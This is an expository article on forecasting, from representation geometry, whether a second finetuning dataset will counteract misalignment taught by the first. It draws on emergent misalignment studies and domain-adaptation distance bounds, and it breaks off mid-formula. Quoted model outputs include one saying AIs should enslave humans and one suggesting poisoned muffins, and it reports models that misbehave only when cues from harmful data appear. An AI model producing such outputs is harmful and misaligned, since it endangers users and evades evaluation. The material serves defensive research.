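# Predicting from representation geometry whether one finetuning dataset will counteract another

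## Finetuning on mixed datasets and how a dataset is represented

Finetuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset, chosen for a purpose such as answering medical questions or writing code. The dataset may also teach the model something unwanted. A developer who suspects this can add a second dataset and train on both, hoping that the second will counteract the first, which roughly means making the unwanted behaviour rarer than it would have been without the addition. At present, developers find out whether this works mostly by training, testing, and training again with other data. Predicting the result beforehand, from the two datasets and the current model, would reduce the need for this repeated training. One family of methods turns each example into a list of numbers, so that a dataset becomes a cloud of points in a space, and tries to predict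 the result from how the two clouds are arranged.

### How finetuning changes a model

In supervised finetuning each example is a pair: a prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ that the model should learn to give. The model goes through the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that the answer really contains. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

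$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 per token. If the probability is 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. The sum includes only the answer's tokens, but their probabilities depend on the prompt, so the same answer can have a very different loss after a different prompt.

The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry for each trainable weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Finetuning consists of many training steps, each of which moves the weights a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is usually averaged over a small batch of examples.

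Most of the experiments below use low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* and which greatly reduces the number of weights to train. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction $BA$, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights. At rank 32, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 786,000, and at rank 1 they hold fewer than 25,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

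The saving comes with little loss of performance at the dataset sizes that matter here. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments on Llama and Qwen models, found that LoRA matched full finetuning on small and medium instruction datasets. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In some settings it also fell behind with large batches, and a higher rank did not close that gap. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the other large matrices of each layer, even with a similar number of trainable weights.

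### Mixed and sequential training

A developer with two datasets can combine them in one run or use them one after the other. In a mixture, examples of both appear throughout training. For instance, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) spreads benign instruction data evenly through harmful finetuning data (interleaving), and varies the added share from 1% to 50%. In sequential training, the model finishes dataset A before it sees any of dataset B.

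These are different computations. If a share $w$ of a mixture comes from B, the expected gradient at weights $\theta$ is

$$g(\theta) = (1-w)\,g_A(\theta) + w\,g_B(\theta),$$

so the two datasets pull on the same weights at the same moment, and an opposing pull from B can keep the model from ever reaching the place where A alone would have taken it. In sequential training B's gradients act on weights that A has already changed. Measurements of B made on the original model may describe that situation badly.

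Evidence from one arrangement therefore doesn't automatically transfer to the other. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, finetuned a model on insecure code until it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, then removed the malice with only 200 benign examples. Their result doesn't show whether the same 200 examples, mixed in with thousands of insecure ones, would have prevented any of the malice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested both arrangements with the same two kinds of data, insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, so their experiments are especially useful for comparing the two arrangements.

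### Emergent misalignment

The insecure code in those studies comes from the best-known case of finetuning data affecting a model's behaviour beyond the task in the data. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported it in February 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They collected 6,000 requests for Python code, paired each with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw, and finetuned several models on the pairs, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The finetuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code about 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary for journalists. Surprisingly, it also gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AIs should enslave humans. It also suggested muffins laced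 with antifreeze to a user tired of her husband, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after finetuning on narrow harmful data.

The headline figure of 20% misaligned answers, against almost none from the original GPT-4o, comes from eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues selected those eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, and that the rate was about 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often such a model misbehaves, but the eight questions are a more sensitive test, and later researchers have kept using them.

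Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. The "secure" dataset pairs the same requests with secure code. The "educational-insecure" dataset keeps the flawed answers, but the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the effect requires both an innocent request and a harmful reply.

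Wang and colleagues got more misalignment from finetuning on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance than from insecure code, and none from correct advice on the same subjects. The effect also depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently across two training runs only in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion parameters. Misalignment appeared late even in the affected models, which had already learned 93% of the coding task on average at the last checkpoint before it appeared. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, and the insecure-code set produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the standard eight questions, averaged over the models. The same 6,000 examples can therefore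 change one model's character and leave another's nearly unchanged, and a forecast based only on the text of the datasets can't account for that difference.

### Scoring answers with a judge model

Measuring these rates requires reading thousands of free-form answers, which in practice is done by another language model, called a judge. In the usual procedure, which Dubiński and colleagues describe in full, GPT-4o reads each question and answer and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer accords with human values. It scores coherence on the same scale using a separate prompt. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence condition is needed because a judge may give gibberish a low alignment score. Without it, the measured rate would rise whenever training damaged the model's fluency, as an appendix to *Emergent Misalignment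 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains.

Such scores are fairly trustworthy for identifying which answers are bad. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), people labelled 320 answers without knowing which condition each came from, and their labels agreed with the judge's at a kappa of 0.87 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). The judge missed about 15% of the answers that people called misaligned and flagged very few that they did not. Scores from different judges also tend to agree. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), the alignment scores of two OpenAI models on the same answers correlated at 0.95. A Google model's scores correlated just as well with those of the older OpenAI model, but fewer of them fell below the threshold.

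A small shift in scores near a threshold can change the misalignment rate substantially. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers under different judges and different rules for a score exactly on the threshold, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Comparing two mixtures under one judge is therefore reasonable, but comparing rates across papers is risky unless the scoring matches.

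A single rate can also miss the behaviour of interest. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, on 3,202 test items. The standard eight-question rate tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But the insecure-code dataset raised discrimination by 0.18, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible score, even though its rate was 0.00. When a second dataset seems to have nothing left to cancel, there may still be a shift that the eight questions don't measure.

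### Turning examples into vectors

To say where a dataset lies, one needs a representation, a rule that assigns each example a vector. Three kinds are in common use.

A text encoder is a separate, usually small model trained to give texts of similar meaning similar vectors, called embeddings. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used one, Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B, to measure how closely a model's output resembled its finetuning data. Embeddings take little compute and can be reused for any model. However, this also means that a dataset of insecure code has the same embeddings whether one finetunes GPT-4o or a model that insecure code hardly affects.

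A hidden state is a vector computed inside the model that is to be finetuned. As the model processes text, each layer produces one at each token position, written $h_{\ell,j}$ for layer $\ell$ and position $j$, and passes it to the next layer. The vector reflects the token at position $j$ and everything before it, as processed by this particular model. In GPT-3 it has 12,288 entries. Directions in the space of hidden states sometimes correspond to a behaviour such as refusal, which is much of the reason to use hidden states for prediction.

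The gradient of a single example is also a vector, and the one most directly related to training, because its negative is the direction in which a gradient descent step on that example would change the weights. It also requires the most computing resources. Even at rank 1, LoRA on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has about 3 million trainable weights, and each example's gradient has one entry per weight. At the start of training, $B$ is zero, so the gradient with respect to $A$ is also zero. All the nonzero entries are therefore in the part of the vector for $B$, and they depend on $A$'s random initial values.

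The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. In a toy example, three numbers describe an answer: how much code it contains, how much advice, and whether it is harmful (1) or sound (−1). An insecure program might be $(3,0,1)$, a secure one $(3,0,-1)$ and a piece of dangerous medical advice $(0,3,1)$. The two programs have an inner product of $9-1=8$ and lengths of $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine is 0.8. The insecure program and the bad advice have a cosine of only 0.1. By this measure insecure code is much more similar to secure code than to harmful advice, although insecure code and harmful advice are the two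 that cause emergent misalignment. Subtracting what the two programs have in common, $(3,0,0)$, changes the point from which they are measured but not the data. The remainders are $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,-1)$, and their cosine is −1.

Betley and colleagues' datasets show that the choice of which part of an example to represent can matter as much. The insecure and secure sets share their prompts, so any representation of the prompt alone makes them identical, even though only the insecure set causes misalignment. The insecure and educational sets share their answers, so a text encoder that reads only answers cannot separate those two. Hidden states taken over the answer can in principle separate all three, because the state at an answer token also carries information about the prompt before it.

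A dataset's representation also depends on which hidden states are used. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* uses the middle layer, which was expected to have the richest representations, and averages over many texts at each of the first five token positions. Kaczér and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a response to build a vector for an "evil" persona, but for another method they joined the states of every fifth layer at every position into one long vector. The long vector works for comparing one text under two versions of a model, but not directly for comparing two answers of different lengths. Averaging makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it can obscure a short signal. Gupta and colleagues note this problem for probes that look for deception in hidden states, where a short deceptive passage can be surrounded by honest text. The same could happen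 with a security flaw that takes up one line of a forty-line program.

Averaging again, over the examples, gives one vector for the whole dataset and can lose information in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues built a set of recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and all the others were harmless. When one recipe in ten is poisoned, the mean of the recipes' vectors is close to the mean for a set of harmless recipes.

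## What it means for one dataset to counteract another

A forecast of counteraction needs a quantity that a later training run can check. Take a starting model, a behaviour and a set of test prompts, and write $b(D)$ for the rate at which the model shows the behaviour on those prompts after finetuning on dataset $D$. The starting model itself has the rate $b(\varnothing)$. Dataset B counteracts dataset A by

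$$C = b(A) - b(A+B),$$

where $A+B$ is the mixture of the two. A negative $C$ means that B strengthened the behaviour. When the behaviour is unwanted, such as giving harmful answers, a positive $C$ is protection. When it is wanted, such as solving maths problems correctly, a positive $C$ is interference. One pair of datasets can show both, on different behaviours.

### What the number depends on

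The choice of test prompts can decide the answer by itself. Kaczér and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful legal advice, after which 25.29% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Interleaving 5% of benign data lowered this to 2.33%, so $C$ is about 23 points. On held-out legal questions the rates were 22.73% without the benign data and 21.20% with it, and $C$ is only 1.5 points. The benign data stopped the harmful behaviour from spreading but left the harmful legal advice nearly as common as before. (Each figure comes from a single training run.)

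Smaller changes to the prompts matter too. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that longer test prompts substantially shifted the measured rate of misalignment. It attributes much of the disagreement about whether benign data protects against misalignment to the short prompts in the standard test. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment also appears more readily when the test prompts share an underlying structure with the finetuning prompts.

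The behaviour must also be specific. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of finetuned models with identical misalignment rates on the standard eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight separately scored behaviours, where 1 is the worst score. Two candidate datasets could therefore lower the standard rate equally and leave models with different faults. A fall in the rate can also hide a loss of coherence, because the usual rule never counts an incoherent answer as misaligned. With 20% benign data, Kaczér and colleagues' legal model gave misaligned answers 0.71% of the time, but its incoherent answers rose from 22.67% to 33.39%.

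The drop in misalignment is far from proportional to the amount of benign data. In the same legal experiment, adding 1% benign data, or about 54 examples to 5,400, halved general misalignment to 12.42%. Increasing the benign data from 5% to 50% lowered it only from 2.33% to 0.62%, but there was little left to remove.

The starting model affects how much one dataset counteracts another, and comparisons between models depend on how one measures the effect. Adding 5% benign data to harmful medical advice reduced misalignment from 19.75% to 4.42% in Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, and from 35.42% to 11.33% in their 32-billion-parameter model. Counteraction is therefore larger in the bigger model if one counts percentage points (24 against 15), but smaller if one counts the share of misalignment removed (68% against 78%). Some models barely shift when trained on harmful data,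 which leaves little to counteract. Across 13 harmful datasets, Domingues and colleagues measured an average shift of 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The sign of the effect can also change between models. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports that some pairs of datasets were complementary in one model and neutral or conflicting in another.

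The order of training data can matter even when the examples are identical. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on two blocks of data, definitions and critiques of research methods, and tested it on questions that require combining two pieces of evidence. Accuracy was 9.55 points higher with the definitions last than with them first. Only this pair of sources, of the five they tested, showed the order effect they had predicted, and another pair showed the reverse. Nobody has a good rule for predicting when order will matter.

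### Counteraction and dilution

The remaining condition is the budget. Suppose a developer trains on $N$ examples in total and takes a share $w$ of them from B. If the gradients stayed roughly constant, A's average gradient would act with a total weight of $(1-w)N$, compared with $N$ when A has the whole budget. A would therefore teach less whatever B contained. This loss is dilution, and one can estimate it by replacing B with the same number of neutral examples, called filler and written $F$ here:

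$$b(A)-b(A+B)=\underbrace{b(A)-b(A+F)}_{\text{dilution}}+\underbrace{b(A+F)-b(A+B)}_{\text{effect of B's content}}.$$

In an invented example, a starting model gives harmful answers to 1% of the test prompts, and to 20% after finetuning on A. At the same budget, the rate is 15% when A is mixed with neutral filler and 4% when A is mixed with B. Total counteraction is 16 percentage points, of which 5 come from dilution and 11 from B's content. This is 84% of the 19 points that A added. A developer who tested only A and the mixture with B would credit B with all 16 points, although neutral filler would have removed 5 of them.

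Adding B to all $N$ examples of A avoids this displacement. Each batch contains a smaller share of A, but the run is proportionally longer, so A's total weight stays at $N$. Kaczér and colleagues add their benign data this way, so displacement does not explain their 23-point fall on general questions. Siboni and Rostami instead hold every run to 6,000 examples, divided equally among its sources. Removing one of seven sources raises each of the others from about 857 examples to 1,000, and the extra examples may cause part of any change in accuracy.

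Neutral filler is hard to find, because data that leaves the starting model unchanged when used alone can still counteract A through its content. For example, ordinary prompts with the starting model's own answers should teach it nothing new. Yet when Kaczér and colleagues mixed these in at 5% as a form of protection, they lowered the legal model's general misalignment to 2.54%, almost as far as benign answers from other sources did. The likely reason is that as A changes the weights, the model's old answers become less probable, so their loss rises and their gradients pull the model back towards its original behaviour. Comparing several unrelated fillers would at least show how much the estimate of dilution depends on the choice of filler.

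### Forgetting after sequential training

If the model finishes training on A before it sees B, the natural measure is $b(A)-b(A\text{ then }B)$. Some of that drop may be forgetting, because further training on almost anything changes weights that A had set, and the behaviour may fade without B opposing it. The control is a run that continues from A on neutral data for the same number of steps. Without this control, a repair such as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues' 200 benign examples shows that the malicious behaviour was easy to remove, but not how much of the effect came from the content of the examples.

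The content of the later data seems to matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a model became misaligned as soon as it trained on risky financial advice and recovered soon after the switch to safe data. The recovery depended strongly on the domain and distribution of the safe data, which should have mattered less if the model were only forgetting the risky advice.

### Counteraction and statistical interaction

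Interaction, in the statistical sense, is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

$$I = b(A+B)-b(A)-b(B)+b(\varnothing).$$

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) applies the same idea to pretraining. It defines synergy as how much the joint contribution of several domains exceeds or falls short of the sum of their isolated contributions.

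Counteraction doesn't require interaction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model scores 60% on a maths test, 70% after training on A, 50% after training on B and 60% after both. B has counteracted A's 10-point gain, but the interaction $I$ is $60-70-50+60=0$. B lowers the score by 10 points with or without A, so one could have forecast the drop from B alone. In Siboni and Rostami's regressions, a separate effect for each source explained most of the predictable variation in accuracy, and adding terms for pairs of sources improved the predictions in two of three settings.

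Protection looks different because harmful behaviour starts near zero. If the rate starts at 1% and B alone leaves it there, the first invented example gives $I=4-20-1+1=-16$, which is the whole counteraction with its sign reversed. At a fixed budget, a fairer comparison uses filler in place of A or B when either is missing, so that the doses match. If filler alone and filler with B both give 1%, then $I=4-15-1+1=-11$, which is the effect of B's content.

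However, whether such a result is a real interaction depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in odds. In the example, B cuts the odds of a harmful answer from 1:4 (20%) to 1:24 (4%), a factor of six. The same factor would take the starting model from 1% to 0.17%. If B alone did that, there would be no interaction in the odds, and the drop in percentage points would be smaller only because the starting rate was already near zero. A test of eight questions with 50 answers each can't settle this, because it would produce on average four harmful answers at 1% and fewer than one at 0.17%.

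### Negative transfer and the choice of baseline

Transfer learning, which uses data from one task to improve a model at another, has long had a name for interference. Negative transfer, in the usual informal definition that Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, give, occurs when using source data reduces performance on the target. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, make this precise. Let $M(S,T)$ be the model that one training procedure produces from source data $S$ and target data $T$, and let $R_T$ be its expected loss on the target task. Negative transfer occurs when the gap

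$$R_T\big(M(S,T)\big)-R_T\big(M(\varnothing,T)\big)$$

is positive. With A as the target data and B as the source, this is interference with A's own task, measured as a rise in loss.

The procedure $M$ must be the same in both terms. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the combined run with the best model that any procedure could train on the target data alone, because the difference might come from the procedure rather than the source data. For example, a model trained on the mixture with a poor learning rate could perform worse than a well-tuned model trained on A alone, and this could be mistaken for interference.

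They also point out that the gap depends on how much labelled target data there is. With none, the target-only model is so weak that almost any source improves on it, but when there is plenty, even a slightly different source can do harm. The same two kinds of data can therefore give negative transfer in one experiment and positive transfer in another.

Whether a mixture appears harmful can depend heavily on the baseline. In Siboni and Rostami's experiments, Qwen3-32B answered 20% of multi-hop questions correctly before finetuning and 22% after training on the seven other task types together, so the mixture did no harm relative to the starting model. With three of those types removed and the budget unchanged, accuracy was 34%, so including them lowered accuracy by 12 points relative to the smaller mixture. A claim that one dataset harms or counteracts another is incomplete unless it names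 the baseline run.

### The argument for geometric prediction

The case for forecasting $C$ from representations, without training on the mixture, rests on four premises:

1. A dataset's representation records what it will teach.
2. Closeness in representation tells whether two datasets affect each other.
3. Geometry also tells whether the effect is help or harm.
4. What one measures before training holds for behaviour after it, in every context.

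The argument can be useful even if only some of its premises hold. If closeness shows only that two datasets are likely to affect each other, a developer knows which mixtures to test. If the developer also knew the sign of the effect, they could choose among candidate datasets for protection. They could skip the test only if all four premises held.

The best evidence that a model's representations can predict what it will learn from a dataset comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They ran each starting model on a set of harmful training examples and on 822 ordinary chat prompts, and measured how far each chat prompt's hidden state lay from the mean of the training prompts. After finetuning, the models' answers were more evil on prompts that had been closer to that mean. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12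 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before finetuning. This is impressive given that the distances were measured before training, but it overstates how well one could predict the evilness of the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model.

A dataset's format matters as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions and reformatted two other datasets in similar ways. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, even though the content was unchanged. The datasets in code format were also much farther from the test prompts in the model's hidden states. This favours using hidden states over any representation that captures only meaning.

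If two datasets have the same representation but different effects, the premise is false for that representation. The insecure and secure code datasets are already such a pair for Li and colleagues' main result, because they share their prompts and every distance in that result is computed from prompts alone. The distances predict only where misalignment will be worst if a dataset causes it.

The second premise, that closeness predicts whether datasets affect each other, also has a plausible mechanism. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, starts from the observation that a model's features (the directions in its hidden states that stand for concepts) overlap. Finetuning that strengthens one feature therefore also strengthens its neighbours, and the most similar ones most. Strong effects between distant datasets, or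 none between close ones, would count against the premise. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) found that training on code improved a small Llama model's score on school maths by 9.40 points, while training on arithmetic improved it by only 3.64, so closeness of subject, at least, is a poor guide. Hidden-state distance has limits too. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the test questions, this distance no longer reliably predicted which versions would get worse answers, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07.

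A more basic difficulty is that counteraction involves three sets of points: A, B and the test prompts. Kaczér and colleagues' benign data covered a wide range of everyday requests, and it protected answers to general questions but hardly changed answers about law. This may be because B works mainly on prompts near B, whether or not B is near A. If so, a forecast should start from the distance between B and each test prompt rather than the distance between A and B.

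*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* again provides the best evidence that geometry predicts the sign of an effect. No single property of the benign data explained which sets worked, but a region in the model's activations predicted it. Rewriting benign data to fall inside that region substantially reduced misalignment in both models, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the candidate sets were all benign, so the region separates protective sets from ineffective ones but may not separate protective sets from harmful ones.

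The sign premise would fail if the same geometric relation accompanied help in one case and harm in another. A plain similarity score could fail this way because it is unsigned and symmetric, as Siboni and Rostami note. Directions in activation space do have a sign, but it may not carry over between datasets. Li and colleagues tested a model trained on bad medical advice that gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the component of its hidden states along its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%. Removing the component along the direction from an insecure-code version of the same model instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

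The remaining premise is that measurements made before training still hold afterwards. Li and colleagues' correlations directly support this, because they computed every distance in the starting model. Siboni and Rostami support it indirectly. They found that the pattern of which sources helped which targets was similar in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, as one would expect if the effects came largely from the data rather than from chance in a particular run. However, they measured that pattern by training, and it agreed much less well with the pattern on a second body of text.

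The effect of training on a model's own answers is hard to forecast from starting gradients. When a model samples its own answers, the gradient on them averages out to about zero, because the model's probabilities already match the distribution the answers came from. Gradient alignment at the start would therefore predict almost no effect, but in Kaczér and colleagues' experiment, adding 5% of such data prevented nine tenths of the general misalignment. The opposing gradient appears only after A has begun to change the model. Forecasts that must hold in every context are even harder to make, since Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on some mixtures scored zero for misalignment on generic prompts but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the harmful data.

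## Distances between datasets and what the error bounds guarantee

Domain adaptation theory, which predates language models, offers a precise version of the premise that the closeness of two datasets predicts whether they affect each other. It studies a classifier that learns from one set of examples, the source, and must perform well on another, the target. Theorems bound the classifier's error on the target by a sum of terms, one of which is a distance between the two sets of inputs. To apply them to interference, one can treat dataset A as the target and dataset B as the source, and ask how much error learning from B can cause on A's task.

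### A divergence estimated with a classifier

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes each dataset by a distribution $D$ of inputs and a function $f$ that gives the correct answer, 0 or 1, for each input. For a language model, the inputs would be prompts, and the two answers might be complying and refusing. A hypothesis $h$ is a classifier that training could produce, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all such classifiers. The error $\varepsilon_A(h)$ is the probability that $h$ gives the wrong answer to a random prompt from dataset $A$.

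One could compare the two prompt distributions by finding the set of prompts whose probability differs most between them. But there are so many possible sets that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate. Ben-David and colleagues therefore consider only the sets that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can pick out:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(D_A,D_B)=2\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim D_A}[h(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\sim D_B}[h(x)=1]\Big|.$$

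The value ranges from 0, when every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ outputs 1 equally often on both datasets, to 2, when some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ separates them perfectly. Two datasets can therefore be close for a simple class of classifiers and far apart for a richer one.

One can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell prompts from A, labeled 0, from prompts from B, labeled 1. If the best classifier gets a share $e$ of a balanced sample wrong, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$. The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess ($e=0.5$) and 1.6 if it gets 10% wrong. The survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) lists a measure of this kind as the proxy A-distance (the letter does not refer to dataset A).

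A linear classifier over 4,096-dimensional hidden states can almost always separate two samples of 2,000 prompts perfectly, even when both come from the same source, so the error rate has to come from held-out prompts. If A's prompts all begin with one template and B's with another, a classifier can separate them by the template alone, and the estimated divergence reaches its maximum of 2 however similar the rest of the text is.

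### The bound on error, and its version for mixtures

Let $\lambda$ be the joint error of the best single classifier, the smallest value of $\varepsilon_A(h)+\varepsilon_B(h)$ that any $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves. Then every classifier $h$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_A(h)\le\varepsilon_B(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_A,D_B)+\lambda.$$

The subscript $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$ marks a variant of the divergence that uses the sets of prompts on which two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier. The error of $h$ on A is at most the error of $h^*$ on A plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on A. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on B by at most half the divergence. Their rate of disagreement on B is at most the sum of their errors on B. Combining these inequalities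 gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of the errors of $h^*$ on A and B.

Developers who train on a mixture need another of the paper's theorems, a bound for training on both datasets together, which is the closest classical result to the question of counteraction. Suppose B supplies a share $w$ of the training examples, every example has equal weight, and $\hat h$ makes the fewest errors on the mixture. Then, with high probability,

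$$\varepsilon_A(\hat h)\le\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\varepsilon_A(h)+s+2w\left(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+\lambda\right),$$

where $s$ collects the allowances for sampling error and shrinks as the datasets grow. The first term is the best that A's own data could achieve. The last is a ceiling on the interference from B, and it rises in proportion to B's share. With a divergence of 0.2, a joint error of 0.05 and a share of 10%, it is 3 percentage points.

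The sampling allowance is usually far too large for such a calculation. For a linear classifier over 1,600 features, with 5,000 unlabelled examples from each dataset, the allowance alone in the first bound is about 9.7 at 95% confidence, although no error rate can exceed 1. The allowance would be much larger for a language model with billions of weights.

Ben-David and colleagues tested whether the bound has the right shape rather than using it to forecast error numerically. They trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, with clothing reviews as the target and other products as sources. Classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing. When they varied the weight on the clothing data, the measured error followed a curve much like the bound's, and the weight that minimised the bound also gave a low error. But for books and DVDs, the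 distance term alone was well above one half, so the bound guaranteed less than random guessing would.

These calculations could leave out $\lambda$ because words of praise mean the same thing for every product, so one classifier can do well on all the reviews. We can't assume this for finetuning datasets that may conflict. If A teaches harmful answers and B teaches harmless ones, a developer wants to know whether a single rule fits both.

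The bound also lets B help only by reducing sampling error. Ben-David and colleagues worked out the weighting that minimises the bound, and found that once A has enough examples (about 3,130 in their setting), the best weight for B is zero, even with an infinite supply of B. At that point A's own examples reduce sampling error enough. The bound has no term for useful skills that B teaches, so it could never predict an effect such as the gain in school maths that Krishna and colleagues got from training on code.

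### Maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance

Other distances compare two clouds of vectors without reference to a class of classifiers. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the maximum mean discrepancy as the largest difference between the averages of a function on the two datasets, over a family of smooth functions. A kernel $k$, which gives the similarity of two vectors, determines the family, and the squared discrepancy works out to

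$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b),$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are random examples from A, and $b$ and $b'$ from B. It is large when examples are more similar to others in their own dataset than to those in the other. If the kernel is the plain inner product, the discrepancy is just the distance between the two mean vectors, and it misses any difference in spread. A Gaussian kernel makes it zero only when the two distributions are identical, but then the result depends on the kernel's width.

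The Wasserstein distance is the least total effort needed to turn one cloud into the other. If $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of mass that goes from point $a_i$ to point $b_j$, then

$$W_1(A,B)=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert,$$

where the mass leaving each $a_i$ and arriving at each $b_j$ must match the two datasets. Unlike the classifier divergence, this distance has no ceiling. Two tight clusters 100 units apart are 100 times as distant as two clusters 1 unit apart, although a classifier separates either pair perfectly.

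The main drawbacks of the Wasserstein distance are that it is slow to compute exactly and hard to estimate in high dimensions. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, though good approximations are much faster. In $n$ dimensions, halving the worst-case sampling error takes $2^n$ times as many examples. That is 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions, and hidden states have thousands of dimensions. Real data usually vary along far fewer directions, so the problem is smaller in practice, but a Wasserstein distance estimated from a few hundred hidden states could still be quite inaccurate.

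If one replaces a share $w$ of dataset P with examples from Q, the mixture's distance from P is exactly $w$ times the distance between P and Q, whether one uses the classifier divergence, the maximum mean discrepancy or $W_1$. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to $w$. In Kaczér and colleagues' legal experiment, the first few per cent of benign data had most of the effect. A developer therefore can't work out how much of B is needed from a distance between datasets alone.

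### A distance that uses labels

If the vectors represent only prompts, none of these distances registers a difference in answers. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, designed a distance for classification data that does use the labels. The obstacle was that two datasets may have unrelated labels, such as kinds of car and breeds of dog, with no natural distance between them. They solved it by representing each label $y$ as the cloud $\alpha_y$ of all inputs that carry it. The cost of moving one labelled example to another is then

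$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\Big(\lVert x-x'\rVert^p+W_p^p(\alpha_y,\alpha_{y'})\Big)^{1/p},$$

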